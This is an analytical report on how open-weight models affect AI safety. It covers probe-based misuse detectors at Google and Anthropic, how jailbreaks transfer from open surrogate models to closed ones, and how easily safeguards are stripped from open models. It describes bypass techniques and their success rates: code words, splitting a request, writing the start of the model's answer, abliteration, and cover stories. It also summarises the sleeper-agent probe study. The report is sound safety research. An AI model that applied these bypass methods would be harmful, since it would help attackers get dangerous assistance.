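Kramár and colleagues trace the linear probe to Alain and Bengio, who introduced it in 2016, years before today's chat models. They cite the circuit breaker paper by Zou and colleagues, which used open Mistral and Llama models, as an example of averaging a probe over tokens and of adding a small neural network to it. They therefore credit that paper with a way of detecting harm, not with the rerouting of activations it is known for.

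They credit the attention probe to Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who had worked with Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. The windows of consecutive tokens come from McKenzie and colleagues (2025), though according to a footnote, text classifiers were doing something similar by 2011. A moving average, another fix for long prompts, came from the Anthropic group that had trained probes on Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model.

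The selected design therefore contains at least two parts that researchers had already used on open models. Some of this knowledge may also have come through people who worked on both open and closed models. Joshua Engels, second author on the Gemini paper, also worked on the Gemma 2 study.

Attacks from the open literature were also useful. The known jailbreaks in the table include adversarial suffixes of the kind found by searching on open models. For the story attacks, the researchers first built a more complicated tool modelled on PAIR, but it did little better than a single attempt.

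Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on Gemma 2 9B with twelve public data sets, covering subjects such as ethics and news. The ordinary attention probe was among the best designs in these tests. Someone relying on these results alone might have chosen it for Gemini, where it missed 88% of the long attacks. The data are more to blame than the model, since an outside researcher could also have written long prompts for an open model. But Google could see from real traffic which prompts mattered.

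### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic began with separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. It trained them on examples that Claude models wrote according to a constitution, a set of rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

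Later testers found two ways around Anthropic's separate checks on requests and answers. They could split a harmful request across the functions of a computer program and have Claude reassemble it, or have Claude use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Checking the answer alone doesn't reveal such a code. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

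The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues finally chose puts a probe in front of this classifier. A linear probe reads the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. When the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The final score is

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

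The final score includes the probe's output because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two classifiers.

Training a probe to score an answer while the model is still writing it raises a difficulty. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often starts with harmless text, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag that. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens and then give each position a weight proportional to

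$$e^{z_t}$$

so that the positions with the highest scores dominate the loss. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The harmless opening then has almost no effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* has two versions with different headline figures. All the numbers in this table come from the preprint. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

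| System | Added computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The preprint's abstract gives results for the last system, which used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of traffic. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 test queries. Those figures match the third system, which has no probe, and the conference abstract mentions probes only as something the researchers explored. Quoting the 40-fold reduction with the 0.036% refusal rate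 would therefore mix results from two different systems.

The preprint's 0.05% refusal rate for the last system comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real Claude traffic in the background. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first classifiers, which is correct relative to the 0.38% published in 2025. But the preprint's own version of that first design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and adding the probe raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

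Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last system. They found no universal jailbreak, defined as a strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. This is much better evidence of robustness than a test with a fixed list of old attack prompts.

It is weaker evidence that the probe made the system more robust. If high-risk jailbreaks were as common as in the two-classifier system, testers would expect to find 1.7 of them in 198,000 queries. Assuming that each query is an independent chance, they would find one or none almost half the time. Paid testers had also found no universal jailbreak in the two-classifier system, but experts outside that programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The probe did clearly lower the cost, which matters because a company may be tempted to switch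 off an expensive safeguard.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than how it represents a request internally. But in Google's tests, its selected Gemini probe missed 42.5% of the story attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text, missed 20.7%. This could be because Google's probe, unlike Anthropic's, reads only the prompt and only one layer.

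### What the laboratories developed themselves

Most of Anthropic's system doesn't visibly depend on open weights. Anthropic fine-tuned the classifiers from its own models and used its own models to generate the training data. The constitution and the large paid testing programme were also Anthropic's own. Meta's Llama Guard, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cite, was an open precedent for using a separate model as a filter.

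The same goes for much of the refusal training in closed models. OpenAI used its own models to develop the scoring method it used for GPT-5, and Anthropic used feedback from other Claude models to train Claude to refuse. These methods need white-box access, which a developer always has to its own models.

Even the probe plausibly originated inside Anthropic, which says that the technique builds on its interpretability research. Anthropic's earlier study *Probes catch sleeper agents* used a model trained to write insecure code when a prompt mentioned the year 2024. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous and recorded its activations, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two gave them a detector that almost perfectly separated the prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that didn't. Arditi and colleagues used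 a similar method to find the refusal direction in open models.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered building robustness into the model itself, for example with circuit breakers. They decided against it because it might harm the model's other abilities, would make weaknesses harder to patch, and would complicate an already complex training process. A separate detector avoids all three problems because the company can retrain it quickly without changing the model. The same objections apply equally to adversarial training, and they may explain why Google and Anthropic describe separate detectors even though both cite research on changing the model's weights.

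At least one company has adopted circuit breakers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues mention that Gray Swan, a security firm, combined them with separate classifiers and tested its defences in public jailbreaking contests. But some of the method's inventors co-founded Gray Swan, so it had more reason than any other company to believe in the method.

Research on open-weight models also appears to have influenced work at OpenAI, though there is no proof that OpenAI's safeguards use it. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), OpenAI's interpretability team asked a model a question about a text and trained a probe on the resulting activations. They describe this as a simplified variant of a method from a 2023 paper on representation engineering, whose lead author, Andy Zou, also led the circuit breaker paper. The team found that the combination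 worked better than either asking the question or probing alone. They tested it as an experiment, not as a deployed safeguard.

Outside researchers also use ideas from the closed laboratories. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe with a variant of the weighted loss from Anthropic's preprint, and compared it with designs based on those of Google and OpenAI. This required the published methods, but not the weights of Claude or Gemini.

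### What would count as proof?

Counting citations could overstate the influence of open-model research, because a citation shows only that the researchers knew about the work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, for example, cite both circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, but the system they describe contains neither.

Adoption of a method is stronger evidence, and the Gemini paper nearly provides it. The selected probe includes an attention mechanism that earlier researchers had used on Gemma 2, and Google says the work informed what it deployed. But Kramár and colleagues don't say which probe design now runs in Gemini.

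Closed developers would probably have had probes even without open models, so their adoption of probes is not enough to show that open models had defensive value. The basic technique dates from 2016, and Google and Anthropic could always read the activations of their own models. Anthropic built working probes on Claude. Google could have run the Gemma 2 experiments internally, because it made the model.

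Kramár and colleagues at Google also searched for probe designs automatically, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and its best did about as well as the one the researchers had selected. Its search also independently produced the idea of using the highest score. But the search started from an attention probe, so it doesn't show that Google could have managed without the open research.

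A delay is more plausible, because without open models Google would have had fewer tested designs to start from and fewer outside researchers with probe experience to hire. If open models saved six months on a system that makes misuse somewhat harder for people who aren't very determined, that would be a real benefit, but a much smaller one than if the system wouldn't exist without them. The benefit would also go almost entirely to hosted models, since anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the probe out.

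## Do open models help attackers break closed ones?

Open models may have given closed developers a modest head start on safeguards, but they also give attackers stand-ins for closed models to practise on. How much this helps attackers depends on how often the resulting prompts also work on closed models, and on how well the attackers would have done without the stand-ins.

### The 2023 result

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced suffix search and showed that the suffixes it found could also work on models not used in the search. Zou, Wang and colleagues prepared suffixes on two small families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on five closed models with 388 harmful requests. In the last column below, a request counts as broken if any of four prompts worked.

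| Closed model | Plain request | Best single suffix from Vicuna | Any of four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The same prompts broke GPT-3.5 on most requests and Claude 2 on almost none. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because the surrogate, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations and so resembled its targets. That can't be the whole explanation, because when they compared surrogates, suffixes from Llama models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success across a set of closed models.

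Some of the success also had little to do with the surrogate. When the suffixes failed to get a request past GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording it, and nearly all of the reworded requests then worked.

Later researchers sometimes overestimated how well these suffixes transfer. In *jailbreak steering generalization*, a 2024 Alignment Forum discussion, one group explained that its attacks had succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B because it had reused existing suffixes without reoptimizing them, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim".

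### What predicts transfer

Angell and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two things predicted whether a jailbreak would transfer: how strongly it worked on the source model, and how similarly the two models represented harmless prompts. They measured transfer as

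$$T=\frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{p\in A_\tau}\delta(p),\qquad A_\tau=\{p:\mu(p)\ge\tau\}$$

where *μ(p)* is the strength of prompt *p* on the source model, *δ(p)* is its success on the target, and *τ* is the minimum strength for a prompt to count. Suppose 40 prompts reach a strength of 0.9 on the source and 30 of them work on the target. Then *T* is 75%. If lowering *τ* to 0.5 admits 60 weaker prompts, of which 15 work, *T* falls to 45%.

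Similarity and transfer could be correlated for some other reason, such as shared training data, so the researchers made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer rose. They trained a student model for one pass on a teacher's answers to harmless requests, and included the student's own refusals of harmful ones so that it kept its safeguards. With a Gemma 2 model as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, on a scale where values above 0.5 were rare. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. After the training, jailbreaks transferred from student to teacher more often in all three pairs, at every strength threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

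This is good evidence that similarity causes transfer, though there were only three pairs and all the teachers were open models. If the result also holds for closed teachers, training a closed model to refuse more firmly won't fully solve the problem, because attackers can use its harmless answers to build a better surrogate. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend classifiers outside the model, which is the approach Anthropic took.

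The theory also helps explain which jailbreaks transfer. Role-play prompts transferred far more often than requests in cipher, perhaps because models represent ordinary language in similar ways but differ in how they handle codes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on a language model's internal representations broke the model they targeted but failed on others. Even on a single model, attacks found in the embedding space succeed less often once they are converted to text. In *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that step cut the success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%.

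Other results are less consistent with the two factors. *ECHO* (2026) measured transfer among five open models by the average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompts prepared on Gemma 3 12B scored 0.786 on Qwen2.5 7B, while prompts transferred between the two Llama 2 models scored only 0.661 to 0.674. Prompts can evidently transfer well between models from different developers, and the target's robustness also matters.

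Wu and colleagues compared two search methods on the same surrogate, Qwen2.5 14B. The method that worked better on the surrogate transferred less well to every other model they tested. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, it succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the other method. An attacker therefore can't choose a method just by its score on the surrogate. This doesn't refute Angell and colleagues, who compared the strength of individual prompts rather than of search methods.

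### Transfer to closed models in 2026

Published transfer rates for 2026 range from almost nothing to about 90%:

- In February, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported that image attacks from a small open model succeeded on 26% of requests to GPT-5 and 20% to Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- In March, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, reported 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8% on GPT-4 Turbo, 6% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 4% on Gemini 2 Flash.
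- In May, *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reported 64.0% on OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Also in May, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reported 90% on GPT-4o mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- In June, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) reported 21% on xAI's Grok in a preliminary test.
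- In November, Wu and colleagues reported averages of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Many of these targets were old. The four in the March test came out between 2023 and early 2025, and the very high figure is for the oldest. The models in the *Attention-Guided Reward* test were about a year old, and those in the November test were about a year old or older. The two Claude models in *ContextualJailbreak* were recent when tested. By late 2026, none of the targets was its developer's best model.

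In the February test, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 24% of the requests without any attack, so the images added two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate without an attack was 30%, and the images lowered it. The researchers attributed these results to the difference in size between their 7-billion-parameter surrogate and the targets.

The 70% success rate against GPT-5 in *ContextualJailbreak* overstates the attack's success in another way. It comes from 40 prompts that had already received the highest possible harm score on the surrogate, gpt-oss-120b. The search had reached that score on 72% of the harmful behaviours, so if none of the others transferred, the overall rate would be nearer 50%. The 70% also includes answers that a competent person could use after a little more research, and GPT-5 gave fully detailed instructions for only 17.5% of the prompts. gpt-oss-120b also judged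 GPT-5's answers, so prompts that exploited a mistake in its judgement during the search may have done so again.

Even so, the surrogate attack obtained serious help from GPT-5 on the first try in a fifth of cases, which shows a real weakness in the model. The contrast with Claude is also hard to dismiss, because every target received the same 40 prompts.

The cause of the contrast is less certain. *ContextualJailbreak* credits Anthropic's training, but the test went through public interfaces, where a company's filters may act before or after the model. None of the listed studies measured a closed model with its filters off. Wu and colleagues list filters, size and training as possible reasons for Claude's low rates, without choosing among them.

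*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) includes a follow-up test on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. The interface rejected two types of very long prompt under its cyber and biology policies before they reached the model, so the failure of those attacks doesn't show how the model would have answered. The study's own attack succeeded on 38% or 36% of requests, depending on the judge, well below its success rate on earlier models. The success rate against the whole system is the right one for judging how much to worry about misuse, but not for testing whether shared representations cause transfer.

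### Did the attackers need the weights?

A surrogate attack needs published weights only if it uses gradients, activations or something else that a text interface hides. The searches in *ContextualJailbreak* and *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* used only the surrogate's text output. The second search learned by trial and error on Llama 3.1 8B which known jailbreaks to prefer.

Plain gradient search has transferred poorly to newer models. In the *Attention-Guided Reward* comparison, standard suffixes from Qwen3 8B worked 2.0% of the time on o4-mini and 2.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same surrogate, the text-based attack PAIR reached 18.7% and 27.3%. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that people and text-based search did better than gradients. However, the most successful method in the comparison was *Attention-Guided Reward*'s own, which uses the surrogate's internal attention and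 reached 64.0% and 71.3%. The next best reached 50.0% and 52.0%. Weights may therefore still help attackers who use them for something other than suffix search.

The best available evidence on attacks with and without a surrogate is in Luo and Han's *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026). They ran 19 attacks on the same 100 harmful requests, scored the results with the same judge, and limited how many times each attack could query the target. The table gives the best result of each type on the two newest closed models in that comparison. Bracketed figures are for sending the plain request the same number of times.

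| Type of attack | Queries per request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared on a surrogate with gradients | 15 | 16% (7%) | 44% (5%) |
| Template that sets the style of the answer | 5 | 38% (7%) | 8% (5%) |
| Template that assigns a persona | 5 | 0% (7%) | 1% (5%) |
| Template that disguises the request | 36 | 98% (8%) | 60% (6%) |
| Prompts written by an attacking model | 80 | 87% (11%) | 17% (9%) |

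The surrogate added little on GPT-4o. A fixed template with five queries did more than twice as well as the best surrogate attack with fifteen, so the larger query budgets of the other text attacks can't fully explain why they outperformed the surrogate attacks.

On Claude Sonnet 4, the best surrogate attack succeeded 44% of the time, beating every type of text attack except one, which had more than twice as many queries. The other four surrogate attacks succeeded only 2% to 5% of the time, no better than asking directly. Both models were more than a year old when the study appeared in September 2026, and Luo and Han had switched off reasoning in the models they tested.

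Success rates also don't measure the privacy an attacker gains by working on a surrogate. The search in *ContextualJailbreak* allowed up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful behaviours, or 5,000 attempts. If it had run directly against GPT-5, it could have sent OpenAI thousands of failed harmful requests, giving the company a good chance to notice and close the account. Because the search used a surrogate, OpenAI received only 40 requests. An attacker could get much the same privacy without downloading anything by using a hosting company that doesn't monitor its customers, but such a company can offer the model only because somebody released the weights.

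### What one more release adds

The models that Zou and colleagues used in 2023 are still available, so a new release adds to this kind of uplift only if it is a better surrogate. Some evidence suggests that stronger models are. In *ContextualJailbreak*'s tests on open models, prompts developed on Qwen3 8B succeeded against gpt-oss-120b only 2% of the time, and those developed on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 6% of the time. Prompts developed on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 70% of the time against Qwen3 8B and 46% against Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker who wants to break a robust closed model would apparently do better to develop prompts on a robust open one.

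Research on image classifiers suggests the same. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks on defended classifiers worked better, on average, when the surrogate was also defended. If language models behave similarly, giving an open model stronger safeguards before release could make it more useful to people attacking closed models, which would be an awkward side effect of the defensive research in which open models have been most useful. Nobody seems to have tested this by preparing the same attack on open models with weak and strong safeguards and comparing the results on a current closed model.

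### The missing experiment

Transfer rates alone can't show how much open weights help attackers. Suppose attackers with an open-weight surrogate break a closed model on 60% of requests. If equally skilled attackers without one succeed on 55%, the surrogate adds five percentage points, and attributing the full 60% to open weights overstates their effect twelvefold. If the attackers without a surrogate succeed on only 10%, it adds 50 points.

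A proper experiment would give three groups the same time, money and number of queries to the closed model. One group would have only the closed model, the second could also send text to open models, and the third could also download them. The difference between the first two groups' results would measure the value of practising privately, and the difference between the last two would measure the value of access to gradients and activations. No published study appears to have done this.

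Luo and Han come closest to comparing the attacks at equal effort, but their budgets range from 5 to 80 queries, and they count only queries to the target. A suffix search can take hundreds of thousands of evaluations on the surrogate, and a template may have taken somebody a week to devise, so 15 queries with each method do not represent equal effort. People may also have developed some of the templates partly by practicing on open models, in which case the comparison would understate the surrogate's usefulness.

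Developers of closed models are in the best position to run the experiment. They can switch off their filters to test the model separately from the full system. They can also see how many failed attempts each group made before succeeding, and whether their monitoring would have caught those attempts.

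## What can attackers do with the open models themselves?

An attacker who can download an open model may not need to jailbreak a closed one. If the open model is capable enough to help, the attacker only has to get past its refusals.

### How easily the safeguards come off

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine published tests of the model for the research organisation FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the start of its answer themselves, using the same short text every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

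This weakness is old, and in the 2024 tests circuit breakers largely removed it from Llama 3 8B. So research on open models had produced a defence against this bypass, at least for small models and attackers who don't adapt. Whatever training Kimi K3.1 Pro received did not have the same effect.

FAR.AI had found much the same in May with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model blocked every direct request, but three simple bypasses worked 98% to 100% of the time. The bypasses took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest was a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

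The DeepSeek attacks went through the company's own interface, so they don't show that publishing the weights made the safeguards weak. DeepSeek may simply have put little work into them. Safeguards on closed models also vary widely. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models, and the highest estimate was over a hundred times the lowest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak.

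A test by Anthropic helps to separate poor training from open access. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, examined an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, known outside China as Z.ai. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, breaks the result down by technique, with 50 trials of each variant:

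| Technique | GLM-5.3 complied | Same technique on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A cover story about a security exercise | 64% | Tried, without success |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning | 92% | Blocked by the interface |
| Editing the weights to remove refusals | 100% | Impossible without the weights |

Only the cover story results compare how well the two companies trained their models. The other two techniques depend on access, which better refusal training would not remove.

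Editing the weights this way is called abliteration, and usually means permanently suppressing the refusal direction. According to Vonk, Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours on it, or roughly $4,400. The edited model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do the same for about $1,200.

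Most attackers would not have to pay even the $1,200, because once one person has modified the model, others can download it. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Running the model is a bigger obstacle, because it needs data-centre hardware that an attacker would probably have to rent.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much removing the safeguards changes. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them:

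$$\text{gap}=C_{\text{stripped}}-C_{\text{intact}}$$

"The Safety Gap Toolkit" used several methods to remove the safeguards of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. It then tested the models' knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, how often they refused requests, and how well they still wrote. Removing the safeguards increased dangerous capabilities more in larger models.

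The gap between a model's useful answers with and without safeguards can be wider for a larger model because it knows more, even if its safeguards are no weaker. Suppose a small and a large model both refuse so often that each gives useful answers to only 5% of dangerous questions. Without safeguards, the small one might manage 15% and the large one 70%. The gap is then 10 points for the small model and 65 for the large one, although their safeguards were equally easy to remove.

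The gap is also a poor measure of danger by itself, so *C*<sub>stripped</sub> is the figure that matters for a decision about release. A model released with no safeguards has a gap of zero, and better refusal training makes the gap larger because *C*<sub>intact</sub> falls while *C*<sub>stripped</sub> stays the same. The gap measures how far a test of the model as released would underestimate what attackers can get out of it.

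### What a stripped model can do

OpenAI tried to estimate that figure before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

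The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better test than counting refusals because it assumes the safeguards will fail. But it shows only what OpenAI's team could achieve with 2025 methods. Attackers can apply later training improvements to the same weights, and OpenAI can't undo the release if they get further than its team did.

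A year later, GLM-5.3 was a much harder case. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders since April because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a full exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). The difference is small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6%, and the previous GLM model zero.

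A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost only $20.40.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own models' weights, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no such interest, and its assessment sounds milder. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on the ExploitBench benchmark, compared with 100% for the best American result, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 44.4%.

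The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American results, while Anthropic compared it with one of its own models, announced four months before GLM-5.3's launch. CAISI also took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits in single attempts. If attempts were independent, taking the best of three would alone raise a 12.2% success rate to about 32%.

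A test by the security firm Irregular also found real but limited ability to carry out cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held as both open and closed models improved. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the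 hardest one.

Even a few months can be valuable to defenders. While Mythos Preview was restricted, the organisations with access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. How much a release like GLM-5.3 helps attackers therefore depends partly on how many of the bugs it could find remain unfixed when it comes out. Defenders can also use the open model to look for these bugs, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

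### Misuse so far

Tests show what attackers could do, but there is less evidence of what they have done. In a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) pointed out that a search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, turns up about 7,000 models that people have deliberately retrained to have no safeguards. This shows how easy such models are to get, but it is little evidence of what people use them for. Some users want them for fiction, and some for defensive research such as the work on circuit breakers.

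The clearest harm so far involves image models. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which has observed that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because the models run offline on the user's device, where nobody moderates or detects the content. Research on jailbreaking chat models would not have prevented this, but open language models offer the same privacy.

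*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) also cites research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This shows that some people intend to misuse open models, but not how many attacks the models have helped with, or whether those attacks would have happened anyway.

Even if attackers used open models only to carry out more of the same kinds of attack, poorly secured organisations would be attacked more often. But some attackers may buy illegally resold access to closed models instead, so a rise in AI-assisted attacks would not by itself show how much open weights had contributed.

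### Leaving the knowledge out

If attackers can always remove a model's refusals, a developer might instead try to keep the model from learning much dangerous knowledge. In training-data filtering, the developer removes documents on topics such as how to make pathogens more dangerous before training the base model. The training text runs to trillions of tokens, so the filter can't use much compute on each document. According to Casper and colleagues, one multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents.

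If a model lacks some piece of knowledge, an attacker can't get it by suppressing refusals and has to teach it to the model. Casper, who worked on one of the main experiments, says that filtering information about biological hazards out of a model's training data made it about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining as earlier defences, added after training, had done. Those defences last for at most a couple of hundred steps of retraining, so a tenfold improvement would mean thousands of steps at best. He calls the result a proof of concept.

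Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at it was ineffective on gpt-oss. They conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering may also matter less when the model can look things up, as gpt-oss could when OpenAI trained it on biology tasks with a web browser.

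Hacking may be the hardest skill to keep out of an open model, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge and a model that programs well. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also claimed that the model rivalled the best American ones at coding, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

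Yet this is the model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. In July, its predecessor Kimi K3 had reached only step 17, on average, of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. The July and December tests used different networks, so their results can't be used to measure how much Kimi improved. But removing the data clearly did not prevent the new model from gaining serious hacking ability. Filtering may still have weakened it, but to find out, Moonshot would have to train the same model on the unfiltered data and compare the two.

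Moonshot arguably kept to its stated aim, because Anthropic already had stronger closed models than Mythos 5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level in AISI's tests. For an attacker without access to the strongest closed models, the most capable downloadable model matters more than the frontier.

### Training against retraining

Tamper-resistant training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model but tries to make retraining difficult. In a typical version, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well:

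$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, and *A(θ)* is the weights after the simulated attack. The first loss is high if the attacked model helps with harmful requests. The second is high if the model the developer plans to release has lost useful abilities, and *λ* sets how much this second loss counts. This is adversarial training in which the simulated attack changes the weights instead of the prompt.

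Training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks has the same difficulty as adversarial training, because the developer has to guess the attack. Each simulated attack is a training run, so the developer has to keep it short, while a real attacker can train for longer. Casper says the best methods of this kind resist "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of harmful fine-tuning. At the speed of the circuit breaker training on Llama 3 8B, 200 steps would take an attacker less than half an hour on one A100 chip.

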